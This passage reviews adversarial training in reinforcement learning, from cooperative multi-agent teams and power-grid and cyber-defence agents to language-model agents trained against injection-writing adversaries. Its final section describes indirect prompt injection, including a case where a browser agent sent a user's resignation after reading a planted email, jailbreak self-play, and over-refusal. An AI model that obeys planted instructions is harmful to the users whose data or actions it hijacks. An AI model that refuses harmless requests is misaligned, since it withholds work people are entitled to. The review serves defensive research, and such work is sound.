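The antagonist-ratio training scheme (ARTS) extends RARL's idea to teams. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) gave each of a team's $N$ agents an adversarial counterpart, so the program trains $2N$ policies. At the start of each episode, it replaces a fixed share of the agents, chosen at random, with their counterparts. The remaining agents try to raise the team's reward and the adversaries try to lower it. Only the adversaries can tell who is on which side.

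The random draw saves a lot of training. With eight agents, half of them hostile, each agent could face 35 combinations of hostile teammates, and training a separate adversary team for each would be impractical. ARTS needs only 16 policies in total.

One test of competitive training used a simulated factory, a five-by-five grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Four or eight agents each had to visit the machines for four tasks and then reach the exit. Two agents could share a position only at certain hubs, so they had to avoid each other elsewhere. The main measure was the proportion of non-hostile agents that finished.

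Agents trained without adversaries never had a completion rate above 50% when at least three-quarters of the team was hostile. In the eight-agent factory, agents that learned independently with 75% adversaries kept their completion rate above 60% when half or more of the team was hostile. The adversaries in these tests usually came from other training runs, and the researchers did not train new ones against the finished agents.

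The agents trained with 75% adversaries, though resilient, did less well in the eight-agent factory when they worked with agents trained purely to cooperate. Phan and colleagues attribute this to conservative behaviour. Adversaries try to block an agent's path, so an agent that can't identify them learns to avoid all other agents. But this test mixed equal numbers of agents from separate training runs, so some of the drop in performance may have come from working with unfamiliar agents rather than from excessive caution.

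Training with only one non-hostile agent per team produced strong adversaries, but the agents performed poorly in every setting. A related problem, self-sabotage, arises when an adversary acts as the agent's partner and is rewarded for a low team score. The adversary can lose on purpose, which teaches the agent nothing about working with a competent but unfamiliar partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that several recent attempts to use adversaries in cooperative training ran into this problem or tried to patch it.

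In a follow-up, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan et al. trained competing teams of varying size instead of keeping the share of adversaries fixed. They report better worst-case performance than standard team training in two domains.

### Evolving a varied set of attackers

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, which limits the adversary more tightly. The adversary may override a set number of actions, such as eight per battle, rather than replace a teammate for a whole episode. It chooses when to attack and which agent to attack, and that agent then takes the action its own network rates worst.

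An adversary with so few attacks tends to waste them early. Let $v(\cdot \mid s_t)$ be the probabilities with which it attacks each agent or nobody, where the state $s_t$ includes the number of attacks left. Each adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-r_t - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(v(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for departing from a reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$ that rarely attacks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. So an attack is worthwhile only if its damage outweighs the penalty.

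A further term rewards the current group of adversaries for attacking different victims at different moments. The program also keeps an archive of past adversaries. It selects the most harmful ones, trains them further against the team, and adds each resulting adversary to the archive if it behaves differently enough from those already there. If it is too similar to an existing adversary, the program keeps either the old one or the new one at random. The team then trains against the selected adversaries.

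Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with team versions of RARL and of RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries without rewarding variety among them. All three used QMIX, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines these estimates into one of the team's return. The table gives win rates averaged over the study's six StarCraft II maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
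|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX alone | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| RARL | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| RAP | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Unlike RARL's teams, ROMANCE's lost almost no performance when nobody attacked. They also learned to adapt to attacks. When an attack drew one unit away from the battle, an ordinary team kept assaulting the enemy, while the ROMANCE team retreated until the missing unit could rejoin. ROMANCE's teams may have kept their normal performance because the threat was mild. A teammate that misbehaves a few times per battle is still worth trusting, whereas most teammates in the harshest ARTS setting were enemies throughout.

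The last column favours ROMANCE because the attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE's own method. The protection also depended on the number of attacks. On one map, where training had allowed eight attacks, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 82% at eight to 67% at ten and 42% at fourteen. RAP's fell from 64% to 14% over the same range.

More recent work keeps this scheme but looks for more harmful attacks on teamwork. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that targets several agents in sequence, and uses RARL, RAP and ROMANCE as baselines. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly split the team into two groups. Their attack hides from one group the observations that reveal most about the other, and changes actions so that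 the groups stop influencing each other. Teams trained this way were more robust under a range of attacks than teams trained with earlier methods, and coped better when some teammates were missing. This adversary minimises coordination rather than reward, so it is only loosely an example of competitive training.

Teams may not need to train against varied adversaries. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained six agents to share resources fairly while some members tried to take more than their share, then trained a best-response free-rider against the finished team. On a measure of how much an agent gains by free-riding, teams trained against one learned free-rider, a population of four, or a league all scored about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed adversary. With only five runs per method, small differences between methods would be hard to detect. A free-rider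 is also rewarded for increasing its own share, which limits how much harm it has an incentive to do.

### Filtering hostile messages

An attacker may corrupt a teammate's messages without changing its actions. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents both this attack and a defence, which the list of competitive defences calls MACRL. One team member becomes malicious but otherwise behaves as before, which makes it hard to spot. A network trained with PPO generates its false messages. The network is rewarded when the team does badly and penalised when a message strays far from the original.

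The defence is a filter in the team's communication system. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to restore the suspicious ones. During training, the developer knows which messages are false and what they originally contained, so the filter can learn from that information. The reconstructor also trains on genuine messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that little harm is done when the detector flags one by mistake.

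Xue and colleagues tested three ways for agents to communicate:

- With CommNet, whose messages arrive after a delay, three predators had to catch prey together. The attack cut their return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another, and the filter brought it back close to the original level.
- With TarMAC, whose messages go to selected teammates, cars had to cross junctions without colliding. On the easy map, their success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On the hard map, the figures were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, but the last two varied so much between runs that the recovery is uncertain.
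- With NDQ, which sends short messages to save bandwidth, the attack sharply reduced the win rate in two StarCraft II battles. The filter restored it to about 60% and 55%.

The researchers then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The return on the predator task fell again, by about 30% and 20%. A filter trained against one attacker was therefore still vulnerable to a retrained one, as was the retrained runner in You Shall Not Pass.

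To address this, they used PSRO, with one stored population of attackers and another of filters. The resulting mixture of filters earned a higher expected return than a single filter in all six tasks with one attacker, by about 3% to 11%. It also did better in two battles with two attackers, although the gain in one was only about 2%. For its main experiments, the paper doesn't describe retraining an attacker against the finished mixture, the test that the single filter had failed, so these modest gains don't measure worst-case performance.

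In 2026, Standen and colleagues developed a more selective attack on messages, which chooses which messages to alter, which agent to deceive and when. The attacker has full access to the agents' networks and calculates which incoming message would most affect the agent's decision. Changing that decision may do no harm, because a good agent often has several ways to succeed, so the attack pushes it towards actions that its own network rates as poor. This was the most damaging attack in half of the 30 scenarios, where it improved on the other attacks by 42% on average. In some of the other scenarios, teams did better under attack than without one, which suggests that they hadn't learned their task very well.

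The targets were two ordinary communication methods, one in which agents share everything they observe and one in which they learn what to send. Neither method is designed as a defence, so the results don't show how well a trained filter would work. Xue and colleagues' detector examines messages as teammates send them, so it might miss a message that an attacker alters later, on its way to a single receiver.

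An attacker may not need to alter the messages. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Misalign, an attack that exploits teammates' reliance on consistent information by perturbing their observations so that their views of the environment conflict. Across 22 tasks, it sometimes matched or beat attacks that first learn to imitate the team, although it required less information. A message filter would have nothing to correct, because each agent would accurately report its perturbed observation.

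### Deciding whom to trust

A message filter checks one message at a time. An agent could also assess its teammates by how they behave over an episode, so it wouldn't have to choose between trusting everyone and avoiding everyone.

Suppose a robot can lift a heavy crate with a teammate or carry small boxes alone. Lifting the crate gives a reward of 10 with a cooperative teammate and −10 with a hostile one, who drops it. Working alone gives 4. If one teammate in ten is hostile, a robot that always trusts its teammate averages 8 but gets −10 whenever the teammate is hostile. A robot that never trusts its teammate gets 4 every time.

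Now suppose that hostile teammates first block a doorway 80% of the time, while sound ones do so by accident 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing the doorway blocked raises the probability of hostility from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%.$$

Lifting the crate is worthwhile only if the probability that the teammate is hostile is below 30%. If the doorway is blocked, the probability is too high and the robot works alone. If the doorway stays clear, the probability drops to about 3% and the robot lifts the crate. This test leaves the robot's average return at about 8, but raises its return with a hostile teammate from −10 to 1.2 and lowers its return with a sound one from 10 to 8.8. More clues would improve both figures. But a hostile teammate that knows about the test can leave the doorway clear and then drop the crate, so the robot has to train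 against adversaries that try to look innocent.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, turned this idea into a training method. "Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a component that may fail in any way, including maliciously. At the start of each episode, chance assigns every team member a hidden type $\theta$, sound or hostile. The agents then seek

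$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)} \Big[ \min_\nu V_\theta(s) \Big],$$

where $H$ is what an agent has observed and done so far, $p(\theta \mid H)$ is its current belief about who is hostile, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ given the true types. Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including ARTS, in effect use the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout, so their agents settle on one compromise for every kind of teammate.

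Computing the belief exactly with Bayes' rule would require knowing the other members' policies, so a neural network learns to estimate it from episodes in which the developer knows the types. The adversary updates faster than the agents, much as in the two-speed method for two-player games. Li and colleagues proved that, as an episode grows infinitely long, the agents do at least as well as they would without updating their beliefs. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth, and in a short battle a hostile teammate may do its damage before that happens.

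The researchers tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging task with four players, and a StarCraft II battle of four marines against three. They froze each team, then trained a fresh adversary to control each member in turn. This is a stricter test than using swapped attackers, as in the ARTS and ROMANCE experiments. Under attack, the teams' reward was close to the highest achievable in all three environments and matched that of agents told the true types. Without an attack, the teams did about as well as teams trained with the standard algorithm the method is based on.

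In the StarCraft battles, the team coordinated better with beliefs than without them. In a version without beliefs, the hostile marine advanced and two half-healthy teammates behaved as if help were coming. They retreated to lure the enemy, which left a badly wounded marine exposed, and the enemy killed it immediately. With beliefs, the non-hostile marines protected wounded teammates and concentrated their fire. They also withstood corrupted observations, which they had never encountered in training.

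These teams were small, and only one member could be hostile in an episode, from beginning to end. An attacker that takes over a trusted teammate halfway through, or several at once, is harder to defend against. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes a later extension that allows up to a set number of corrupted members. It also says that the earlier robust training methods it reviews assume an explicit model of the attack. The paper instead studies how a team can learn while hidden attackers are already among its members.

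## Does the protection carry over to attacks and conditions absent from training?

The StarCraft marines that learned whom to trust also coped with corrupted observations, which they had never met in training. It is easy to read too much into a result like that, because an agent can meet at least four kinds of novelty after training:

- **Another adversary of the same type.** It has the same powers but a different policy, as when researchers swapped adversaries between training runs or trained fresh ones against Go programs.
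- **A stronger adversary.** It has more force, new powers or better training, as when balanced pendulums met pushes beyond the training range.
- **Another attack route.** For example, a car that trained against hostile drivers may have to cope with falsified sensor readings.
- **Ordinary changes in the environment.** Nobody is attacking, but something is different, such as the masses and frictions in the robot experiments.

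A training method that protects agents against one kind of unfamiliar challenge may not protect them against another. In the QARL experiments, for instance, Langevin sampling helped robots cope with altered physics but made them easier for a new adversary to beat.

### Driving

A driving agent may need all four kinds of protection. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which trains a simulated car among road users that follow hostile but plausible paths. The scenes come from recordings of real traffic. Training works as follows:

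1. A generator that has learned from recorded traffic proposes several paths for the hostile vehicle.
2. The program estimates the agent's return for each path by comparing it with the agent's own recent paths through that scene. This is much cheaper than simulating every combination.
3. The program picks path $k$, with estimated return $\hat J_k$, with probability proportional to $\exp(-\hat J_k/\tau)$, and the agent trains on the resulting scene.
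4. The program also compares pairs of paths and adjusts the generator to favour the more harmful one. A penalty keeps the generator close to recorded traffic.

The temperature $\tau$ works much as it does in QARL. Near zero, the program always picks the worst path, and agents learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. The method worked best at $\tau = 0.1$ and was little better than domain randomisation at $\tau = 5$. Because the adversary tries to lower the agent's total return, it can also succeed without causing a crash, for example by making the car stall at a junction.

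The researchers trained agents in five ways and tested each in five kinds of traffic. The table gives crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms, with five training runs for each. CAT and SAGE are other methods of generating hostile traffic (this CAT is unrelated to the force schedule of the same name).

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic only | Hand-written attacks | CAT | ADV-0, fixed generator | ADV-0, learning generator |
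|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% |

The SAGE row is the fairest test of transfer to another adversary of the same type, because none of the agents had trained on SAGE. Full ADV-0 training cut crashes against SAGE by 22% compared with training on recorded traffic alone. Training against the fixed generator was enough to achieve most of that reduction.

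However, ADV-0 also cut crashes by 24% in recorded traffic without an attacker. Its reductions under attack ranged from 22% to 30%, so much of the benefit may come from better driving in general. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the rival methods often do well against their own attacks and get worse against unfamiliar ones. For example, agents trained on hand-written attacks did as well against CAT as agents trained on CAT did. Even the best agents still crashed in 16% of ordinary scenes.

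Agents trained against the fixed generator lost 4.9% of their reward when they faced the stronger, learning generator. Agents trained against the learning generator lost 2.5%, but they had already trained against that type of adversary, so only the 4.9% figure measures transfer to a stronger one.

To test ordinary changes, the researchers picked out dangerous and unusual scenes from the real recordings and left them unaltered. When other vehicles reacted to the car, ADV-0's agents had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for agents trained with CAT, 74% for those trained on hand-written attacks and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, since it concerns events that really happened. But when the other vehicles didn't react, agents trained on hand-written attacks had slightly more time to spare before a collision,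 on average, than ADV-0's agents (1.60 seconds against 1.53).

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. If $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the agent's return in adversarial traffic and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a state, then the return in real traffic is at least

$$J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]},$$

where KL measures how far the adversary's paths depart from the traffic model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the square root is about $140\,V_{\max}$. If returns can't be negative, the guarantee is therefore empty unless the average KL is below about 0.00005, which leaves the adversary almost no room to attack. The formula also measures distance from a model of traffic, so it applies to real roads only as far as that model is right.

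In 2021, Kuutti and colleagues retrained a driving agent against an ensemble of adversaries that controlled the car in front. To stop the agent from forgetting how to drive normally, they penalised it for departing from its original behaviour in ordinary traffic. The retrained agent collided less often when it faced new adversaries of the same type.

### Power grids

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, an agent keeps a simulated grid running by rerouting power and adjusting generators. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked the winner of a 2020 contest with an adversary that could cut one power line about every four hours of simulated time. They then froze the adversary and retrained the agent against it, so this is competitive training with only one side learning. For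 comparison, they retrained agents against two random attackers, one of which favoured heavily loaded lines.

A score of 0 is what an agent gets for doing nothing on an undisturbed grid, and 100 is the best possible.

| Attacker in training | No attack | Random attacker | Random, favours loaded lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
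| Random, favours loaded lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Protection carried over from the stronger attacker to the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Agents trained against random attackers did better against random line cuts, but they scored lower against the learned attacker than the agent trained without any attacker. A developer who tested only with random line cuts would have missed this weakness.

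The score of −39.0 comes from a test against the adversary the agent trained with. Pan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the retrained agent. Even against the familiar adversary, the grid still failed, though the retrained agent kept the power on for about 28 hours of a three-day scenario, up from less than four. The benefit was clearest with no attack, when the retrained agent avoided blackouts in every test episode.

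Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, compared leading agents from two of these competitions, one with an opponent that cut a line every day and one without. Three agents built for the competition with the opponent scored 64 to 74 when the opponent was absent and 45 to 61 when it was present. An agent from the other competition fell from 58 to 19 when the opponent was added. The opponent was random and of the same type in training and testing, so the comparison shows only that practice with line cuts helps against line cuts. As Omnes and colleagues point out, it also includes just one strong agent without such practice.

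In their next test, they simulated the loss of each attackable line at every step and checked whether any other line would overload. The best agent was clearly better prepared than the rest. But another agent, which had scored 52 against the opponent, was mostly no better prepared than a simple program that had scored 11. The agent may have been good at recovering from a cut, which this test didn't measure.

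*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports lower but less variable rewards when agents train with an opponent, and interprets this as a sign of more robust policies. But the variation is between five training runs, so the result shows that training is more consistent, not that an agent can handle an attack it has never met.

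### Computer networks

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studied defenders of a simulated company network. The defenders came from work on a public contest, CAGE Challenge 2, in which the attacker starts on an employee's computer and follows one of two fixed scripts to try to reach and disrupt an important server.

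Potteiger and colleagues replaced the scripts with attackers that learn. They gave some attackers the same reward as the contest and others a staged reward for each step towards the server. They also let some attackers flood machines with traffic and break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server. KEEP is a recent defender designed to cope with different network layouts.

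| Attacker | Contest winner, original powers | Contest winner, new powers | KEEP, original powers | KEEP, new powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, contest's reward | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Learned, staged reward | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |

The contest winner failed against an attacker that had the original adversary's powers but a better policy. That attacker disrupted the server two-thirds of the time. KEEP stopped every attacker with the original powers and failed only against those with greater powers.

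The researchers then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts. The attacker's success fell from 0.63 to 0 when it had both new powers, and from 0.71 to 0.08 when it had only the stealthy break-in. These are large improvements, though KEEP did slightly worse against the old scripts. However, Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender only against attackers it had trained with, and the first half of their paper shows that such a test can be a poor guide to how a defender handles new attackers.

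Other work on the same network used milder tests. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained defenders against one script and tested them against both, without retraining. Against unfamiliar attackers, the defenders did about as well as an earlier agent, but a script doesn't search for a defender's weaknesses. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a controller to choose between specialist defenders, and the combination did better than any specialist alone. The contest winner has a similar design, with one policy for each script and a rule for choosing between them. Its collapse suggests that covering all the known attackers is not enough.

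### When the attack takes another route

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar attacks comes from attacks that tamper with what the agent observes, so it applies only indirectly to adversaries that act in the environment. Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey that most defences suit particular types of attack and none covers them all.

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) tested the successor to ATLA, whose agents train against a learned adversary that corrupts their observations. The test exposed these agents to random noise instead, which ought to be easier to withstand, and compared them with agents from WocaR and the paper's own RAD-PPO, two methods that use no attacker in training.

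| Training method | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, random noise | HalfCheetah, no noise | HalfCheetah, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA's successor | 3449 | 1564 | 6289 | 3414 |
| WocaR | 3136 | 3242 | 3993 | 4128 |
| RAD-PPO | 3473 | 3415 | 4426 | 4387 |

The agents trained against one learned adversary lost about half their return in the noise test. This failure is more worrying because the noise alters the agents' observations, as the adversary did in training. The size of the drop is surprising, since ATLA's best HalfCheetah agent had kept a higher return even under targeted attacks, so it would be good to see another team repeat the test.

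RAD-PPO works by minimising a form of regret. Let $z$ be the observed state, $a$ the agent's action and $N(z)$ the set of true states that could lie behind the observation. The method minimises

$$D(z) = R(z, a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D(z')],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $z'$ the next observed state. If a car's sensors report a gap of 10 m that might really be 8 m, a manoeuvre that is fine at 10 m but causes a crash at 8 m has a high $D$. The agent therefore learns to keep more distance, without ever meeting an attacker.

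Belaire and colleagues also attacked the sensors of a simulated car on a highway, where every method scored about 22 when undisturbed. With one older defence, only 5% of the attacks changed the car's decision, but its score still fell to about 4. With a version of the regret method, 60% of the attacks changed the decision, yet it scored 20. Counting how often an attack fools an agent can therefore be misleading, because the count ignores how much each mistake lowers the score. The regret version, which scored best, was trained with generated adversaries, so the results are stronger evidence against relying on a single adversary than against using adversaries in general.

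Attacks can also differ in how they develop over time. The usual bound limits each perturbation $\delta_t$ separately, so an attacker may push an observation or action hard one way and then hard the other way a moment later. Liang and colleagues, who developed a method called GRAD, considered perturbations linked over time by a second limit:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

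A steady wind or a slowly drifting sensor fits this description better than independent jolts do. The second limit rules out some attacks, but an agent trained on rapidly changing perturbations may have had little practice with a small error that persists in one direction. GRAD therefore treats the agent and this kind of attacker as players in a game and searches for an approximate equilibrium.

None of this shows whether training against hostile drivers would help a car whose sensors are under attack. The driving, grid and network results above don't either, because their attackers all act in the environment.

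### How to test a defence

If the training adversary is much weaker than a best response, an agent's return against it can be far above the agent's true worst case. A high return may therefore mean either that the agent is robust or just that the adversary is weak.

Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, trained an attacker and a defender together on a simulated network service. Within 200 episodes the defender was earning large rewards while the attacker's were deeply negative. This could mean that the defender was excellent or that the attacker failed to learn. The network attackers trained by Potteiger and colleagues show how much a poorly trained attacker can overstate a defender's strength. An attacker trained with the contest's reward succeeded 3% of the time against the contest winner, while one with the same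 powers and a better reward succeeded 66% of the time.

Researchers who study image classifiers have run into the same problem. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that tests against attackers who don't adapt to a defence give unreliable results, and that a defence deserves trust only after a test against an optimal adversary. No one can train an optimal adversary for a large game, but a sound test can get closer than most of the studies above:

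1. **Freeze the agent and train several fresh adversaries from different starting points.** Report the most harmful one, not the average. It also helps to borrow adversaries trained against other agents. In the power-grid study, the third-placed agent did worse against an adversary trained on the winner (−64.9) than against one trained on itself (−50.6).
2. **Report how much compute the attackers used.** Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker for 1.25 million time steps. A defence that survives that much training might not survive a hundred times more, and in Go some attacks succeeded only after long periods without progress.
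3. **Include other types of attack.** These should cover stronger versions of the training adversary, other routes such as altered observations, and plain random noise, which is cheap and caught out the agents in the regret study.
4. **Measure the return with no attack, in both familiar and altered conditions.** Otherwise an agent can look robust because it does very little, or look as if it resists attacks when it has simply learned the task better.

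### RoAd-RL

A shared benchmark would make such tests easier to compare. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents software that combines any agent with a choice of attacks and defences. Mohan and colleagues used it to test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with agents trained by three algorithms to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a highway. Their main measure is the agent's average return across several attack strengths, divided by its return when undisturbed, so a score of 1 means no average loss.

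Some defences did more harm than the attacks. In one lander test, the attack alone reduced the score to 0.79, and adding a detector meant to catch suspicious observations reduced it further, to −2.02. A simpler defence, which averages the last three observations, raised the score from 0.59 to 0.75 in the hardest lander test. But it nearly halved the score of the highway agent trained with SAC, which the attacks hadn't harmed. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong despite these mixed results. It would also do nothing against a constant error, because averaging three readings with the same error leaves the error unchanged.

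Another highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. Since altering its observations never changed its return, the agent may hardly be using them, and the constant score may not show that it is robust.

All the attacks in RoAd-RL alter observations and need access to the agent's network, and all the defences process observations after training has finished. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training, attacks that don't need this access, and environments with several agents to future versions. The benchmark therefore can't yet compare methods of competitive training or train a new adversary that acts in the agent's environment.

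## Does it work for language-model agents?

Reinforcement learning can also train language models to browse the web and use other software. The agent observes text, such as the user's request and the pages it has opened, and acts by replying or issuing commands to click, type or run a program. It receives a reward for completing the user's task.

Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can act in this environment. An attacker may plant an instruction in the text, hoping the agent will follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from tests of the company's browser agent. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive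 instead.

In competitive training for such an agent, the adversary is a second language model that writes the planted text. This text changes the environment rather than the agent's observations, since the agent sees the page as it really is. The text is part of the page, just as a hostile driver is part of the traffic. The agent can't ignore the page, as it also needs information from it. The limit $\varepsilon$ has no obvious equivalent for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers instead limit where and how often the adversary may write.

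Related work trains chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out a harmful answer. The adversary plays the user, and an episode may be a single question and answer. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), an early example, alternates between training the adversary model and the chat model.

### How the two models train

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, introduced a method called ARLAS, which works as follows:

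1. The program picks a web task, such as booking the cheapest flight, and gives the agent invented private details about its user, such as a password.
2. The adversary reads the task and the current page, but not the private details. It writes an injection, which the program inserts at a random line of the page.
3. The agent reads the altered page and chooses an action. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent leaks a private detail, completes the task or runs out of steps.
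4. Both models update to raise their own rewards.

Both models first imitate successful episodes by larger models, because untrained they succeed too rarely to learn much. For the updates, the program runs 16 episodes of each task and compares their final rewards. Every action in episode $g$ gets the weight

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

If four episodes earn +1 and twelve earn −1, actions in the successful episodes get a weight of about 1.73 and actions in the rest get about −0.58. Training makes actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all 16 episodes earn the same reward, the weights are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

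*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a third model that writes new tasks and gets the most reward for tasks the agent solves about half the time. Training takes place in a simulated web, where a frozen model predicts what each page will look like after a click. To train the adversary, the program takes an episode in which the agent succeeded without an attack, replays it up to a chosen step and inserts an injection. The adversary gets a reward only if the agent now fails, so it gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

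The adversary can also react during an episode. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), it can use the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts to revise its next injection. Against an untrained agent, this feedback raised the adversary's success rate from 29.6% to 38.8%.

Competitive training needs a way to decide who won. ARLAS searches the agent's actions for the private details, while CoER uses programs that check what the agent did and whether it finished the task. AdvSim2Real uses another language model as a judge. The judge reads the same planted text as the agent, so an injection could in principle mislead both.

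### Rewards that discourage refusal

An agent that does nothing can't follow an injected instruction, so the rewards have to discourage inaction. In ARLAS, the agent gets +1 for completing the task and −1 for leaking information or failing the task. The agent and the attacker both get −1 when the agent fails without a leak, so the game isn't zero-sum, although the paper calls it that. The agent also has no reason to stop when a page looks dangerous, because it gets the same −1 for failing safely as for leaking.

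CoER gives the agent 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for obeying the adversary. Suppose that by carrying on, the agent would finish safely with probability $p$ and otherwise fall for the attack. Carrying on is better than giving up if

$$p - (1-p) > -0.2,$$

or $p > 0.4$. Under ARLAS's rewards, it is better at any $p$ above zero.

For chat models, the equivalent risk is a model that refuses harmless questions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both adversary and agent. The adversary starts from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and it disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. The agent loses reward for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless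 one, and the adversary gains what the agent loses. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

Without enough of this pressure, a model can stop answering harmless questions too. Liu and colleagues report that an older defence, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B but also cut the share of harmless questions it answered in one test from 92.4% to 0.4%.

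They also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the agent gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, where "safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer at 0 or above. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. Since the agent could refuse everything, its equilibrium score must be at least 0. If some prompt led to an answer that scored below 0, the adversary would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium. However, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

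*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) covers six kinds of attack on agents that use tools, including misinformation and hostile tool descriptions. The agent's reward combines safety and usefulness, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward. The adversary therefore still benefits from an attack that makes the agent useless without making it unsafe.

### Keeping the attacks varied

A language-model adversary tends to settle on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed model, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the model kept learning too.

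ARLAS trains the agent against all past versions of the adversary, each with equal probability, while the adversary trains only against the latest agent. This agent leaked information in 34% of episodes with the strongest adversary, compared with 41% for an agent trained only against the latest adversary. CoER keeps past versions of both sides. This slightly raised the share of tasks completed safely under attack, from 51.7% to 54.1%, in a single training run per setting.

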